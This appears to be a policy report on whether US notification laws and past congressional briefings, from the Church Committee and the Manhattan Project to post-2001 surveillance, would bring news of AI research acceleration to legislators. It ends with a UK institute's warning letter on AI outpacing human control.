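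Church worried more about what the NSA could do than about what it had already done. He said on the television programme *Meet the Press* in August 1975 that he knew "the capacity that is there to make tyranny total in America", according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). He wanted every agency with such technology to work within the law and under proper supervision. The committee later called the NSA's abilities a national asset that could be "turned against the American people".

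### The reforms and later misuse

The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House created one the following year. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a special court to issue warrants for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines for the FBI. President Carter issued an executive order with new rules for intelligence agencies, but his successor revoked the order in 1981.

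Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) credits the committee with helping to make surveillance of citizens, which had been routine and illegal, an exception that required legal authority and real oversight. Snider, writing in 1999, thought the NSA became especially scrupulous about Americans' messages. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency again intercepted some Americans' messages without the court's warrants, and only a few members of Congress knew.

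A later case shows that misuse can happen even when the court is involved. Since 2008, Section 702 of FISA has let the government compel American companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without a separate warrant for each target. The FBI may search some of these messages for an American's name, but only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

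In an April 2022 opinion, the FISA court described searches that broke this rule. The FBI had looked up 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. It had also run a search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran that search said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search.

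These searches were far less serious than the campaign against King. The reforms did not stop officials from searching for protesters and political donors without good reason, but they helped bring the searches to light, because rules limited what officials could search for, reviewers checked for violations, and a court recorded them. The court also saw early signs that new FBI procedures were working. The government published the court's opinion, with redactions, only in May 2023, almost three years after the protests.

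### What the agencies' defenders say

The agencies faced real threats. The FBI counted 89 terrorist bombings in the United States in 1975, and the committee accepted that informants had prevented violence, including a plan to dynamite two city blocks. General Allen testified that the NSA's watch lists had helped prevent a major terrorist attack.

The broadest programmes were much less productive. An FBI intelligence official said submitting names to the NSA had yielded very little of value. Congress's auditors estimated that 1.3% of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. The FBI replied that the estimate did not cover investigations of groups.

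Other critics dismissed the committee itself as a vehicle for Church's presidential campaign, which he announced in March 1976, or said that it undermined the agencies' security and credibility. In December 1975, gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, and some of the agency's supporters blamed the climate created by the congressional investigations, although the committee had not revealed his name. Tower agreed that the agencies had committed excesses and needed more oversight, but warned Congress not to restrain the president "unnecessarily" on national security.

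The objection to exposure most relevant to AI companies is that it discourages firms from helping the government. Tordella predicted this, and Snider himself had recommended keeping the telegraph companies' names secret. After the committee published the names, a House subcommittee berated the companies' executives in public and customers sued. Snider wondered whether he had ruined the government's relations with industry.

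He later concluded that he had not. Companies kept cooperating, but they involved their lawyers more and put agreements in writing. This is one insider's impression, and nobody can count the companies that quietly declined to help. It still deserves some weight because Snider had argued against naming the companies and later became the CIA's inspector general.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

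A company that tells the NSA how fast its research is moving is doing something very different from the telegraph companies, because a speed-up figure contains no private messages and sharing it breaks no promise to customers. SHAMROCK is more relevant to what might happen afterward, if officials who have heard about a better model ask to use it.

The companies agreed in 1945 to let the Army copy foreign governments' messages. Twenty years later, with the messages on magnetic tape, the same arrangement let the NSA search for individual Americans. AI acceleration could produce a similar change in months. An agreement to let an agency test one model could become an agreement to let it use a far more capable successor, without anyone outside the company and the agency reconsidering the terms. If the agreement expired with each new model, someone would at least have to review it.

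AI companies would probably understand this better than the telegraph companies did. They know what their models can do, and when officials use a model on the company's own computers, the company may be able to see what they ask for. If the model runs on an agency's classified network, the company might know no more about its use than Western Union's executives knew about the microfilm machine.

The findings also weaken the argument that officials would refuse to take part in abuses. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was lawful or ethical. Some lawyers did object. In early 1973 the CIA stopped helping the NSA monitor telephone calls for evidence of drug trafficking, after the CIA's general counsel warned that this might be illegal, but the NSA continued for several more months.

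The abuses of the 1960s also took a lot of work. If an analyst needed one minute for each telegram, reviewing 150,000 a month would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full time. The NSA official who briefed Snider said nobody looked at ordinary Americans' telegrams because staff were too busy with foreign ones. AI could read all of them. It could also do much of the work of COINTELPRO, in which agents had to write the anonymous letters themselves. FBI headquarters approved about three COINTELPRO actions a week over 15 years. The same models could also help with hacking or political strategy.

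Fewer staff would also mean fewer witnesses. The committee reconstructed events from memos, couriers' letters and participants' testimony. If AI systems did most of the work, investigators would depend heavily on the systems' logs, which they could read only if someone had kept them and an outsider had the right to see them.

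## Does existing law already require Congress to be told?

No American law requires anyone to tell Congress that AI research is speeding up. But since the Church Committee's investigation, Congress has passed several laws that require the executive branch to report secret activities. Some of these laws could apply when an agency learns of AI acceleration or uses the models behind it. They place the duty to report on officials, so a company that briefs an agency is not required under them to brief Congress too.

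| Law | Trigger | Recipients | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activities (50 U.S.C. 3091–3092) | Any intelligence activity, including significant planned ones | Both intelligence committees | None in days; officials must keep them "currently" informed | Agency heads may take account of the need to protect very sensitive secrets |
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | A hidden US effort to influence conditions abroad | Both intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | Normally before the action begins | Ordinary spying, diplomacy, military activity and police work |
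| Special access programmes (10 U.S.C. 119) | A new Pentagon programme with extra limits on access | Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers | 30 days before the programme begins | The Defense Secretary can give some details to committee leaders only |
| Sensitive military cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395) | A risky cyber operation against certain foreign targets | The same four committees | 48 hours after the operation | Covert actions, and exercises to which the affected countries consent |

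### Intelligence activities

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but the committees cannot veto a planned activity. The section does not fully define an intelligence activity, although the term includes covert action and financial intelligence.

A companion section, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts a similar duty on the heads of agencies. They must also hand over any information about these activities that either committee requests. But they have to do this only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods or "other exceptionally sensitive matters".

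An official could use that phrase to delay a report or limit who reads it, but it is a weaker excuse for telling the committees nothing. The president's own duty has no such qualification, and the law does not authorise officials to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure.

In practice, the agencies decide what to report. *ICD 112*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, treats whether written notice is needed as a judgement based on the facts known to the agency. A U.S. House of Representatives committee pointed out that the directive also applies to intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, such as the NSA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), an agency generally has 14 days to notify congressional committees,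 but that period starts only when the agency decides that an activity is significant enough to report.

### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

The president must approve each covert action in a document called a finding. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* normally requires him to send it to both intelligence committees before the action begins. If there is no time to write a finding first, he has 48 hours to produce one.

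In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may send the finding only to the Gang of Eight. He must give them written reasons, tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists, and describe it to them in general terms. Within 180 days he must either show the finding to the full committees or give the eight a new statement of reasons, and he can renew the restriction this way indefinitely. The law also covers cases in which he tells nobody in advance. He must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

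Congress added the 180-day review and the general description in 2010. The House Intelligence Committee had wanted to let the committees decide when to limit a briefing. The White House threatened a veto in July 2009, and the House eventually accepted the Senate's milder changes (Congressional Research Service, 2013).

The Gang of Eight exception covers only covert action. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials also brief the eight on other very sensitive intelligence activities, although the statute does not address this. Officials who told only these eight members about AI acceleration would therefore be relying on custom, unless the acceleration was part of a covert action.

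### Special access programmes and cyber operations

A special access programme limits access to information more tightly than its classification level normally would. Under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start one until it has notified the Armed Services and Appropriations committees and waited 30 days. The section also required annual reports on costs and milestones, but that requirement ended on December 31, 2021, according to a note in the code. The defence secretary may restrict details in the section's reports to committee leaders, but this power does not cover the notice that a programme is about to start.

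Intelligence agencies have a similar arrangement, called controlled access programmes. An agency must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders before creating one, and the Director of National Intelligence must brief them on each programme at least twice a year.

Section 395 of the same title of the U.S. Code covers cyber operations by the armed forces against a foreign country or terrorist organisation that the United States is not openly fighting. It applies only if the operation carries at least a medium risk of, for example, unintended damage, detection or political retaliation, or if the Defense Secretary chooses to report it anyway. A neighbouring section requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to brief the committees every quarter on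 its cyber operations, including clandestine ones.

### How these laws apply to four cases

| Case | Duty to tell Congress | Committees likely to have jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| A company volunteers acceleration figures to the NSA | Arguable | Intelligence |
| The NSA tests an undisclosed model | Arguable; clear if it creates a controlled or special access programme for the tests | Intelligence; Armed Services and Appropriations for Pentagon programmes |
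| An agency uses the model in an operation | Clear for covert action, significant intelligence operations and sensitive military cyber operations; usually none for police work | Intelligence, or Armed Services and Appropriations; Judiciary for police work |
| Only CAISI or the Treasury is told | Usually none | Senate Commerce and House Science for CAISI; Senate Banking and House Financial Services for the Treasury's work on financial security |

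**A company volunteers figures.** The NSA could say that it has not spied on anyone, and that hearing from an American company about its own research is routine contact with industry. A committee could answer that an agency is doing intelligence work if it receives such figures to judge the American lead over China. That argument would be stronger if the NSA asked for monthly figures or used them in an intelligence assessment. Even then, the NSA would be the first to decide whether the matter was significant. If a committee learned of the figures and demanded them, the agency would have to argue that they did not concern an intelligence activity or were exceptionally sensitive.

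The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and allows it to work with companies voluntarily on the security of their models. The Act's AI provisions do not require the NSA to tell Congress what it learns about those models. By contrast, the Act requires the CIA to report every 90 days on certain actions it takes against drones near its installations. The Act also repealed a provision on trends in strategically important technologies, which might have given the intelligence committees another way to hear about AI.

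**The NSA tests a model.** Here the agency itself is acting, on the president's instructions. That favours a duty to report, because the intelligence directive's examples of reportable activities include significant activities that the president has specifically ordered. But a test meant to protect American computers may count as cybersecurity rather than intelligence. A test of whether the model could read foreign governments' messages would be much harder to classify as cybersecurity.

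Executive Order 14409 does not remove any of these duties, since its Federal Register text requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". But even a proper notice might contain little about acceleration, because the order's tests measure only hacking ability.

**An agency uses the model.** Suppose the NSA uses an undisclosed model to copy files from a foreign ministry. This is plainly an intelligence activity, and the directive's list of reportable matters includes new collection techniques that differ significantly from earlier ones. Under the 2025 Act, the NSA must also report significant changes in how much intelligence it collects on a foreign country, and what caused them. If the model doubled that amount, the agency would presumably have to mention the model.

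If the CIA used the model to secretly influence a foreign election, the president would need a finding. If the armed forces used it to disable a foreign power grid, the 48-hour rule would probably apply. Other cases are less clear. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has worried that the military overuses the label "operational preparation of the environment", which covers activities that prepare for a possible mission. The label can keep those activities from the intelligence committees. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that section 395 left oversight of some preparatory cyber operations unchanged, although Congress has since rewritten the section's definition of a sensitive operation. The overlap between military and intelligence work has also caused confusion about which committees should oversee it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert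 Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018).

These laws offer less protection against misuse at home. The legal definition of covert action covers only efforts to influence conditions abroad, and the law prohibits covert actions intended to influence American politics. The president must promptly report illegal intelligence activities, but this depends on someone in the executive recognising that they are illegal. Police use of a model in an ordinary criminal investigation would probably trigger none of the four main laws. A newer rule, however, requires the FBI to tell party leaders and the heads of the intelligence and judiciary committees within 15 days of starting a counterintelligence assessment or investigation of a federal candidate or officeholder.

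**Only CAISI or the Treasury is told.** Receiving a company's figures to help it test models would not normally make CAISI's work an intelligence activity. The Treasury is a closer case because the law covers financial intelligence. If its intelligence staff used the figures to assess threats to banks, the duty to tell Congress might apply. It probably would not apply if the figures went to the Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

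Two further laws in the U.S. Code cover secret programmes at civilian agencies. The first requires departments outside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to notify their oversight committees and party leaders 30 days before starting a special access programme. The second, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, covers similar programmes elsewhere in the government, including those the president orders. Under this law, the agency must tell only the four party leaders 30 days in advance, and it cannot spend money on the programme until it has briefed them. These laws could matter if the White House created a tightly restricted programme to collect companies' acceleration figures, but a phone call or a single confidential report would hardly count as a programme.

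A company can therefore affect whether Congress has a legal claim to the information by choosing which agency to tell.

### Does the president control access to secrets?

Defenders of presidential power argue that a statute cannot always force the president to share secrets. They often cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a worker a security clearance. The Court added that the president's authority over national security information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

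On a broad reading, Congress cannot take away an authority it did not give, so the notification laws would bind the president only when he judged disclosure to be safe.

Congress has a good reply. In the same opinion, the Court wrote that judges are reluctant to intervene in these matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and the notification laws are such provisions. The Constitution also gives Congress its own powers over the armed forces and public spending, so the president's authority need not be exclusive. Congress has also forbidden the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, by statute, to reduce the defence committees' existing access to classified programmes.

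Congress's reading fits *Egan* better. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether a president can refuse a committee classified information that a statute entitles it to, and the two branches usually settle such disputes by negotiating.

An older case is closer to an AI company's situation. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the government had asked for help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Ford administration sued to stop it. In *United States v. AT&T*, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to give either branch an absolute right to prevail and pressed them to compromise. If an AI company agreed to give a committee its correspondence with the NSA, the executive could also sue to stop it. The executive would have a weaker case for blocking the company's own research figures, which contain no government requests.

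### What Congress can demand without a notification law

Much of what Congress hears depends on officials' choices. General Rudd may have told Senator Warner about the Mythos tests because he thought the law required it, or as a courtesy. For some sensitive intelligence activities, officials brief only the leaders of the two intelligence committees, known as the Gang of Four. The Congressional Research Service found no basis for this practice in statute or in the committees' rules, though members have reportedly accepted it. Even the 14-day deadline comes from a directive that the Director of National Intelligence could rewrite.

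The main intelligence reporting laws set no penalty for an official who fails to report. Congress can best enforce them through funding, because the U.S. Code bars agencies from spending money on an intelligence activity that Congress has refused to fund. Congress could also make part of the NSA's budget conditional on a yearly report about AI acceleration.

A congressional committee can subpoena the company directly, without proving that anyone carried out an intelligence activity. Enforcing a subpoena against an official is harder, because criminal contempt cases normally depend on the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. Committees can also question officials and company executives at hearings, in closed session if necessary. But a committee has to have heard of the acceleration before it can use these powers to investigate it.

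Company staff could tell Congress. When people outside the government sign a secrecy agreement for an intelligence activity, the U.S. Code requires the agreement to state that it does not bar disclosures to Congress. An AI researcher who signed one to work with the NSA could therefore speak to Congress without breaking that agreement. The rule does not cover the researcher's confidentiality agreement with their employer.

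## How well have secret briefings restrained the executive?

Legislators gain little from a right to hear secrets if they cannot act on what they hear. Five American cases show what members of Congress could do with secrets that officials had shared.

| Case | Whom officials told | When | Detail and staff help | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Seven congressional leaders | About 20 months after the Army set it up | An outline of the bomb and its cost; no staff | Congress supplied the money |
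| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77 | 18 members | While decisions were pending | Broad access and about 20 staff | The committee shaped policy, usually towards more nuclear development |
| Warrantless surveillance, from 2001 | A few leaders at first | Within about three weeks | Briefings with little or no staff help | No known change before the press exposed it |
| CIA interrogation, from 2002 | A few committee leaders at first | After the CIA had used its harshest techniques | Partial and sometimes false accounts | No known change for years |
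| Telephone records, from 2006 | The intelligence committees, and later most members | Nearly four years in, for most members | A paper to read | Congress renewed the law twice, then ended bulk collection after a leak |

### The Manhattan Project

The Army began building the atomic bomb in 1942 with general funds that Congress had given to its engineers, without asking Congress for money for the bomb. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held legislators to the same rule as everyone else, that nobody could learn about the project "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

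By early 1944 the Manhattan Project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide from Congress without help from its leaders. On President Roosevelt's orders, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the government's chief wartime scientist Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall met with Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House on February 18. Stimson described the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the likely power of the bomb, and Marshall explained how the project fit into the strategy for winning the war. The three congressmen promised their full support and said they would get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators received a similar briefing in June.

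Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* is an interview with Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced how the project's funding got through Congress. Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". One senator got a call an hour before his briefing telling him not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson searched the floor debate records and found no one questioning the item.

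Some members of Congress did notice the Manhattan Project. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that Congress was growing restless. The project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, yet members could get no official information about what it was. The Army had already refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending visit the site in Washington State. Now Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

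Engel held out for more. In May he and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days inspecting the plant in Tennessee, and they came back convinced that the Army had spent the money well.

The Manhattan Project briefings did not restrain anyone, and officials did not intend them to. There is no sign that the seven congressional leaders who were briefed questioned whether to build the bomb or how to use it. But the Army told them only because it needed a large appropriation, and it let Representative Albert Engel visit the project because he could challenge the next one. An AI company that pays for its own research does not have this reason to approach Congress.

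### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, Congress wanted a permanent role in nuclear policy, so it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the model for Senator Slotkin's proposed committee on AI. The scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal thought the success of the wartime secret might have encouraged Congress to rely on a small group again.

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as unusually strong. The Atomic Energy Commission already had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to supply any nuclear information the committee requested. The committee had about 20 staff, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It also handled all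 nuclear bills, so an agency that displeased it could not take its legislation to another committee.

The committee also insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had to submit any plan to share restricted nuclear data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave Congress time to block it. The committee seldom had to use such powers, because officials preferred to settle disagreements first. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission from 1953, withheld some information, arguing that he was also a confidential adviser to the president. After a long fight with the committee, he declined another term in 1958. The committee's senators approved his successor, John McCone, only after he gave assurances about how he would run the agency.

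Green and Rosenthal, writing in 1961, thought the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history. A senior Republican Senate aide quoted in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) said it "wasn't really that effective", though the aide was arguing against a new joint committee at the time.

The more serious criticism is that the committee used its power to promote what it oversaw. Its members believed in nuclear power. They pushed the commission to expand its programmes, started projects that presidents opposed, and rejected budget ceilings that ruled out projects they wanted. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then, critics also thought it had paid too little attention to reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons.

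The joint committee also guarded its information from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years and was a senior member of Foreign Relations, but he did not know how many nuclear weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the joint committee in 1971. He was then shocked by how close the committee was to the officials it supervised. Other members of Congress mostly followed the committee's advice, partly because few knew enough to disagree.

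Congress abolished the committee in 1977 through *Public Law 95-110*, which gave the right to be kept informed to the ordinary committees responsible for nuclear matters.

A joint committee on AI could go the same way. If its members thought their main task was to beat China, they might respond to news that research had doubled in speed by asking how to double it again. In that case, they would not restrain the executive, even though they were well informed and influential.

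According to the Congressional Research Service, the Joint Committee developed its powers over several years, helped by determined members and an executive that did not resist very hard. The wording of the law does not explain the committee's strength, because Congress used the same wording when it set up the intelligence committees in the 1970s, and their experience after 2001 was very different. A new committee would lack one of the Joint Committee's best tools, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law.

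### Warrantless surveillance and the Rockefeller letter

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without a warrant. The Offices of Inspectors General (2009) of five agencies reported jointly that briefings for Congress began about three weeks later, on October 25. Bush had reserved the right to decide when telling members would be consistent with national defence.

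Senator Jay Rockefeller responded promptly to a secret briefing but could not fully evaluate what he was told. He had become vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003, and he attended the briefing on July 17 with the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, and their House counterparts. In a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that same day, he wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel. He felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008) reprints the letter.

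According to Talking Points Memo, Rockefeller was not allowed to discuss the programme even with other senators on his committee. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the reporter James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

The dispute became public in December 2005, after the New York Times revealed the programme. Bush and his advisers cited the briefings as evidence that Congress had been involved. Rockefeller released his letter and replied that members had never had a chance "to either approve or disapprove" the programme, in a statement reproduced in Progress Pond's *Vice Chairman Rockefeller Reacts to Reports of NSA Intercept Program*. Roberts told The Washington Times (2005) that he was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been so worried at the time. The letter's date supports Rockefeller on that point, but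 his critics could fairly say that in more than two years he found no way to act on his concerns beyond writing it.

Better staff might not have been enough, since even the NSA's own lawyers had not seen the legal reasoning for the programme that a senator might have asked them to explain. emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013) summarises a leaked draft report by the agency's inspector general. When the NSA's general counsel asked to read the Justice Department's legal opinion, Cheney's lawyer refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. In December 2003 the same lawyer turned down a request from the inspector general and the agency's deputy general counsel.

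HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs* reports that General Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, insisted that senior members had been well informed throughout. In the same article, Representative Jane Harman, who had received some of the briefings, recalled asking Attorney General Alberto Gonzales whether there were any other undisclosed intelligence activities. She said he looked her in the eye and told her there were not.

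Other committees did not immediately get access to the files when the programme became public. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2007) made at least nine formal requests over the next 18 months, and then issued a subpoena.

### The CIA's interrogation programme

The CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda, in early 2002. It waterboarded him that August and first briefed leaders of the intelligence committees about its new methods in September. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, asked the agency several times for more information. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014), CIA officials knew that Graham would be gone in January 2003, so they put off further briefings until he had left.

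Later briefings contained false statements. According to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*, the CIA falsely told committee staff that it gave detainees a chance to cooperate before using harsh techniques. It also credited those techniques with information that it had obtained from Abu Zubaydah in other ways. PBS's *Leaked documents show CIA misled Bush administration* quotes the Senate committee's conclusion that the methods and conditions were "brutal and far worse than the agency communicated to policymakers". Those policymakers included the White House, so an official who briefed Congress in good faith could have passed on errors.

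The committee discovered this only when it stopped relying on briefings and read the CIA's records. Senator Ron Wyden (2014), in *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, recalled that he and Rockefeller had called for an investigation in 2005. The committee did not vote for one until 2009, after President Obama had banned the techniques. Its staff went through more than 6.3 million pages, according to Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014). The committee published a 499-page summary in December 2014, twelve years after Graham's questions.

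The CIA's director, John Brennan, rejected the committee's account of how the agency had briefed Congress, and Republican members wrote a long dissent that also dealt with the briefings. Brennan and the Republicans both acknowledged that the CIA had made significant mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report*, Steven Aftergood thought the investigation was impressive oversight because the agency had ignored questions and given inaccurate answers. The investigation was good history, but it came too late to affect anyone the CIA had held.

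Anyone who briefs a committee on AI acceleration will also rely on records that someone else controls. The NSA might honestly repeat a company's speed-up figure without knowing what the company left out. Staff would have a much better chance of noticing the omission if they could read the internal benchmark results, as METR did.

### The telephone records

From 2006 a secret court approved orders that made telephone companies hand over records of nearly all their customers' calls, though not what people said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had to renew periodically. Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

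The Obama administration replied that Congress had known about the programme. In December 2009 the Justice Department had sent the intelligence committees a classified paper on it. According to Techdirt's *White House Knew That Mike Rogers Withheld Details Of NSA Surveillance*, both committees invited all members to read the paper before Congress renewed the law in February 2010.

The arrangement failed the following year. On February 2, 2011, Assistant Attorney General Ronald Weich (2011) sent the committees an updated paper. The Senate committee told senators about it six days later, but the House committee decided not to share it with other members, as Representative Justin Amash revealed in International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program*. Many of the affected members had entered Congress that January, so they never had a chance to see the earlier paper. emptywheel's *65 2010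 House Freshmen Re-Authorized PATRIOT with No Notice* counts 65 of these new members who voted to renew the law in 2011.

Emptywheel's *Mike Rogers Says 4 Briefings Recently Makes Up for Withholding Information* (2013) reports the reply of Mike Rogers, who chaired the House committee, that he had held classified briefings before the vote. But a member who did not know the programme existed would have had little reason to attend or to ask about telephone records.

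Even the members who read the papers may have been misinformed. Wyden showed that the papers overstated the value of a related programme that collected records of internet use, and the intelligence agencies later agreed, according to emptywheel's *Mike Rogers Invitation to Dance* (2013). The administration could prove that committees had offered the papers to members, but it did not say how many had read them.

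The offer was still legally useful to the executive. The Obama administration's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013) defended the programme partly by arguing that Congress had renewed the law after being notified of the bulk collection. Some of the legislators who voted for renewal had not known about it.

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Members could have done so when the law came up for renewal in 2010 and 2011, but they could not argue about the programme in front of voters until after the leak.

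### Who leaks?

Officials defend narrow briefings by saying that legislators cannot keep secrets. The best-known example is the Pike Committee's report. The committee investigated the intelligence agencies for the House while the Church Committee did so for the Senate. Unredacted's *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes* (2018) explains that the agencies "loaned" the committee documents on the understanding that it would publish nothing without the executive's approval. President Ford asked the House to suppress the finished report, and the House agreed on January 29, 1976. The Village Voice, a New York weekly, published it on February 16 after the CBS reporter Daniel Schorr supplied a copy.

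Time reported that the House voted 269 to 115 to investigate the leak. Schorr refused to name his source, and the ethics committee decided by a single vote not to hold him in contempt. Nobody ever established who had leaked the report, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). Pike suspected that the CIA had done it to discredit his committee, MuckRock's *Thanks to the CIA, you can read the report* notes. Schorr and other journalists had already reported much of the contents. The case badly damaged Congress's reputation for discretion, but it is poor evidence that legislators leak more than officials do.

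Officials and their contractors have leaked a great deal. An essay published at the time in The New York Review of Books attributed many of the leaks during Pike's investigation to the executive branch and the intelligence agencies. Snowden worked for an NSA contractor. Aftergood (2014) found that the Manhattan Project, one of the most closely guarded programmes in American history, had to investigate more than 1,500 possible leaks. By February 1943, a year before Stimson told the Speaker of the House about the bomb, American counterintelligence agents knew that the Soviet Union was getting information from the project's Berkeley laboratory.

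Legislators are not especially discreet either. Rayburn later told a historian that he had caught one of the seven briefed members talking to a reporter and had persuaded the reporter not to publish. If the story is true, one in seven of the briefed legislators leaked, compared with about one leak investigation for every 80 of the project's 120,000 workers. The comparison is very rough, because an investigation is not a proven leak and seven people are a tiny sample. But it suggests that secrets escape from the executive mainly because so many people there know them. Warner's remark about Mythos in 2026 is also a reminder that a senator may repeat in public what an official told him in private.

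### Why some briefings mattered

Early briefings helped members restrain the executive only when they also had some power over the decision. The Joint Committee could hold up an agreement for 30 days, and Engel could obstruct an appropriation. Rockefeller learned of the surveillance while it was still going on, but he had no vote on it and could not tell the colleagues who might have joined him in cutting off its funding. The custom of briefing only the Gang of Eight on sensitive matters other than covert action leaves members in much the same position.

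Legislators' ability to restrain the executive depended more on their staff and access to documents than on how many of them were briefed. The Joint Committee had experts who could follow a technical argument, and the Senate's investigators found the CIA's false statements by checking them against the agency's own files. When officials controlled both the facts and the explanation, members could not tell whether a briefing was complete or misleading.

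Early notice, real power and expert staff don't guarantee that legislators stay independent. The Joint Committee had all three and still became an ally of the industry it oversaw. Disagreement among its members, and other committees with access to the same facts, would have made that less likely.

The briefings on the surveillance programme and the telephone records became a formality. Their main effect was to let officials say, after each secret had come out, that they had told Congress.

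These cases probably make secret briefings look worse than they are. The three programmes that followed the September 11 attacks are well known because something went wrong and somebody exposed it. When a committee persuades an agency to drop a bad idea, the record usually stays classified, and an official who abandons a plan because he would have to explain it to senators may leave no record. Nobody knows how often such things happen, so the history is more useful for understanding how briefings fail than for estimating how often they fail.

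## Legislatures outside the United States

American and Chinese companies develop most of the strongest AI models. A legislature in another country may therefore have to overcome secrecy from two executive branches to get information, its own and that of the developer's home country, which can influence what the developer shares abroad.

In Britain and Australia, unlike in the United States, ministers sit in the legislature and normally come from the party that controls its lower house. Members can question them face to face but seldom outvote them. The European Parliament can amend and reject laws but, unlike Congress, cannot formally propose them.

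### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 to test advanced models, is the British body best placed to hear about AI acceleration. It belongs to a government department, not an intelligence agency, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

In November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, reported in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls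 for global action* (2026).

Burnham received the letter on November 29. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other House of Commons committees, and the government published all four pages. Legislators and the public learned of the warning about a day after the prime minister did, and no intelligence agency had to declassify it.

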